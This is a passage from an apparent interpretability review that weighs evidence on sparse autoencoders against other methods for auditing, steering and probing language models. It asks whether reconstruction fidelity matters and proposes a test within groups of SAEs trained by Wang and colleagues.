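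SAEs can reveal things that people weren't looking for, but so can other methods, which did so more often in the larger comparison. SAEs may still be better at finding behaviour that rarely shows up in what a model writes. Neither study tests this well, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to show the behaviours, and many of them appeared in ordinary conversation.

### Where fidelity could make a difference

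Of these studies, only the two sets of human ratings compare SAEs that differ in fidelity by design, and they measure how clear the latents seem. Wang and colleagues compare legibility with steering, Guo and colleagues compare ways of choosing latents, and the auditing and probing studies compare SAEs with other tools. A poor result for SAEs in general doesn't show whether an SAE with higher fidelity would do better.

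Most of these uses don't involve the reconstruction. Someone who reads latents needs the encoder and some examples. Steering adds a decoder direction to the original activation. When Guo and colleagues switched latents off, they kept the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. In these cases, better reconstruction can help only if the training that produced it also produced better latents.

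The SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained could provide a more direct test. They cover five designs for each of the three models and six L0s, which makes 18 groups of five SAEs with the same model, width and L0. Within each group, a researcher could check whether SAEs with lower reconstruction error are also better for steering. Each group has only ten pairs of SAEs to compare, but the 18 groups together have 180, and differences in model or L0 could not explain the result.
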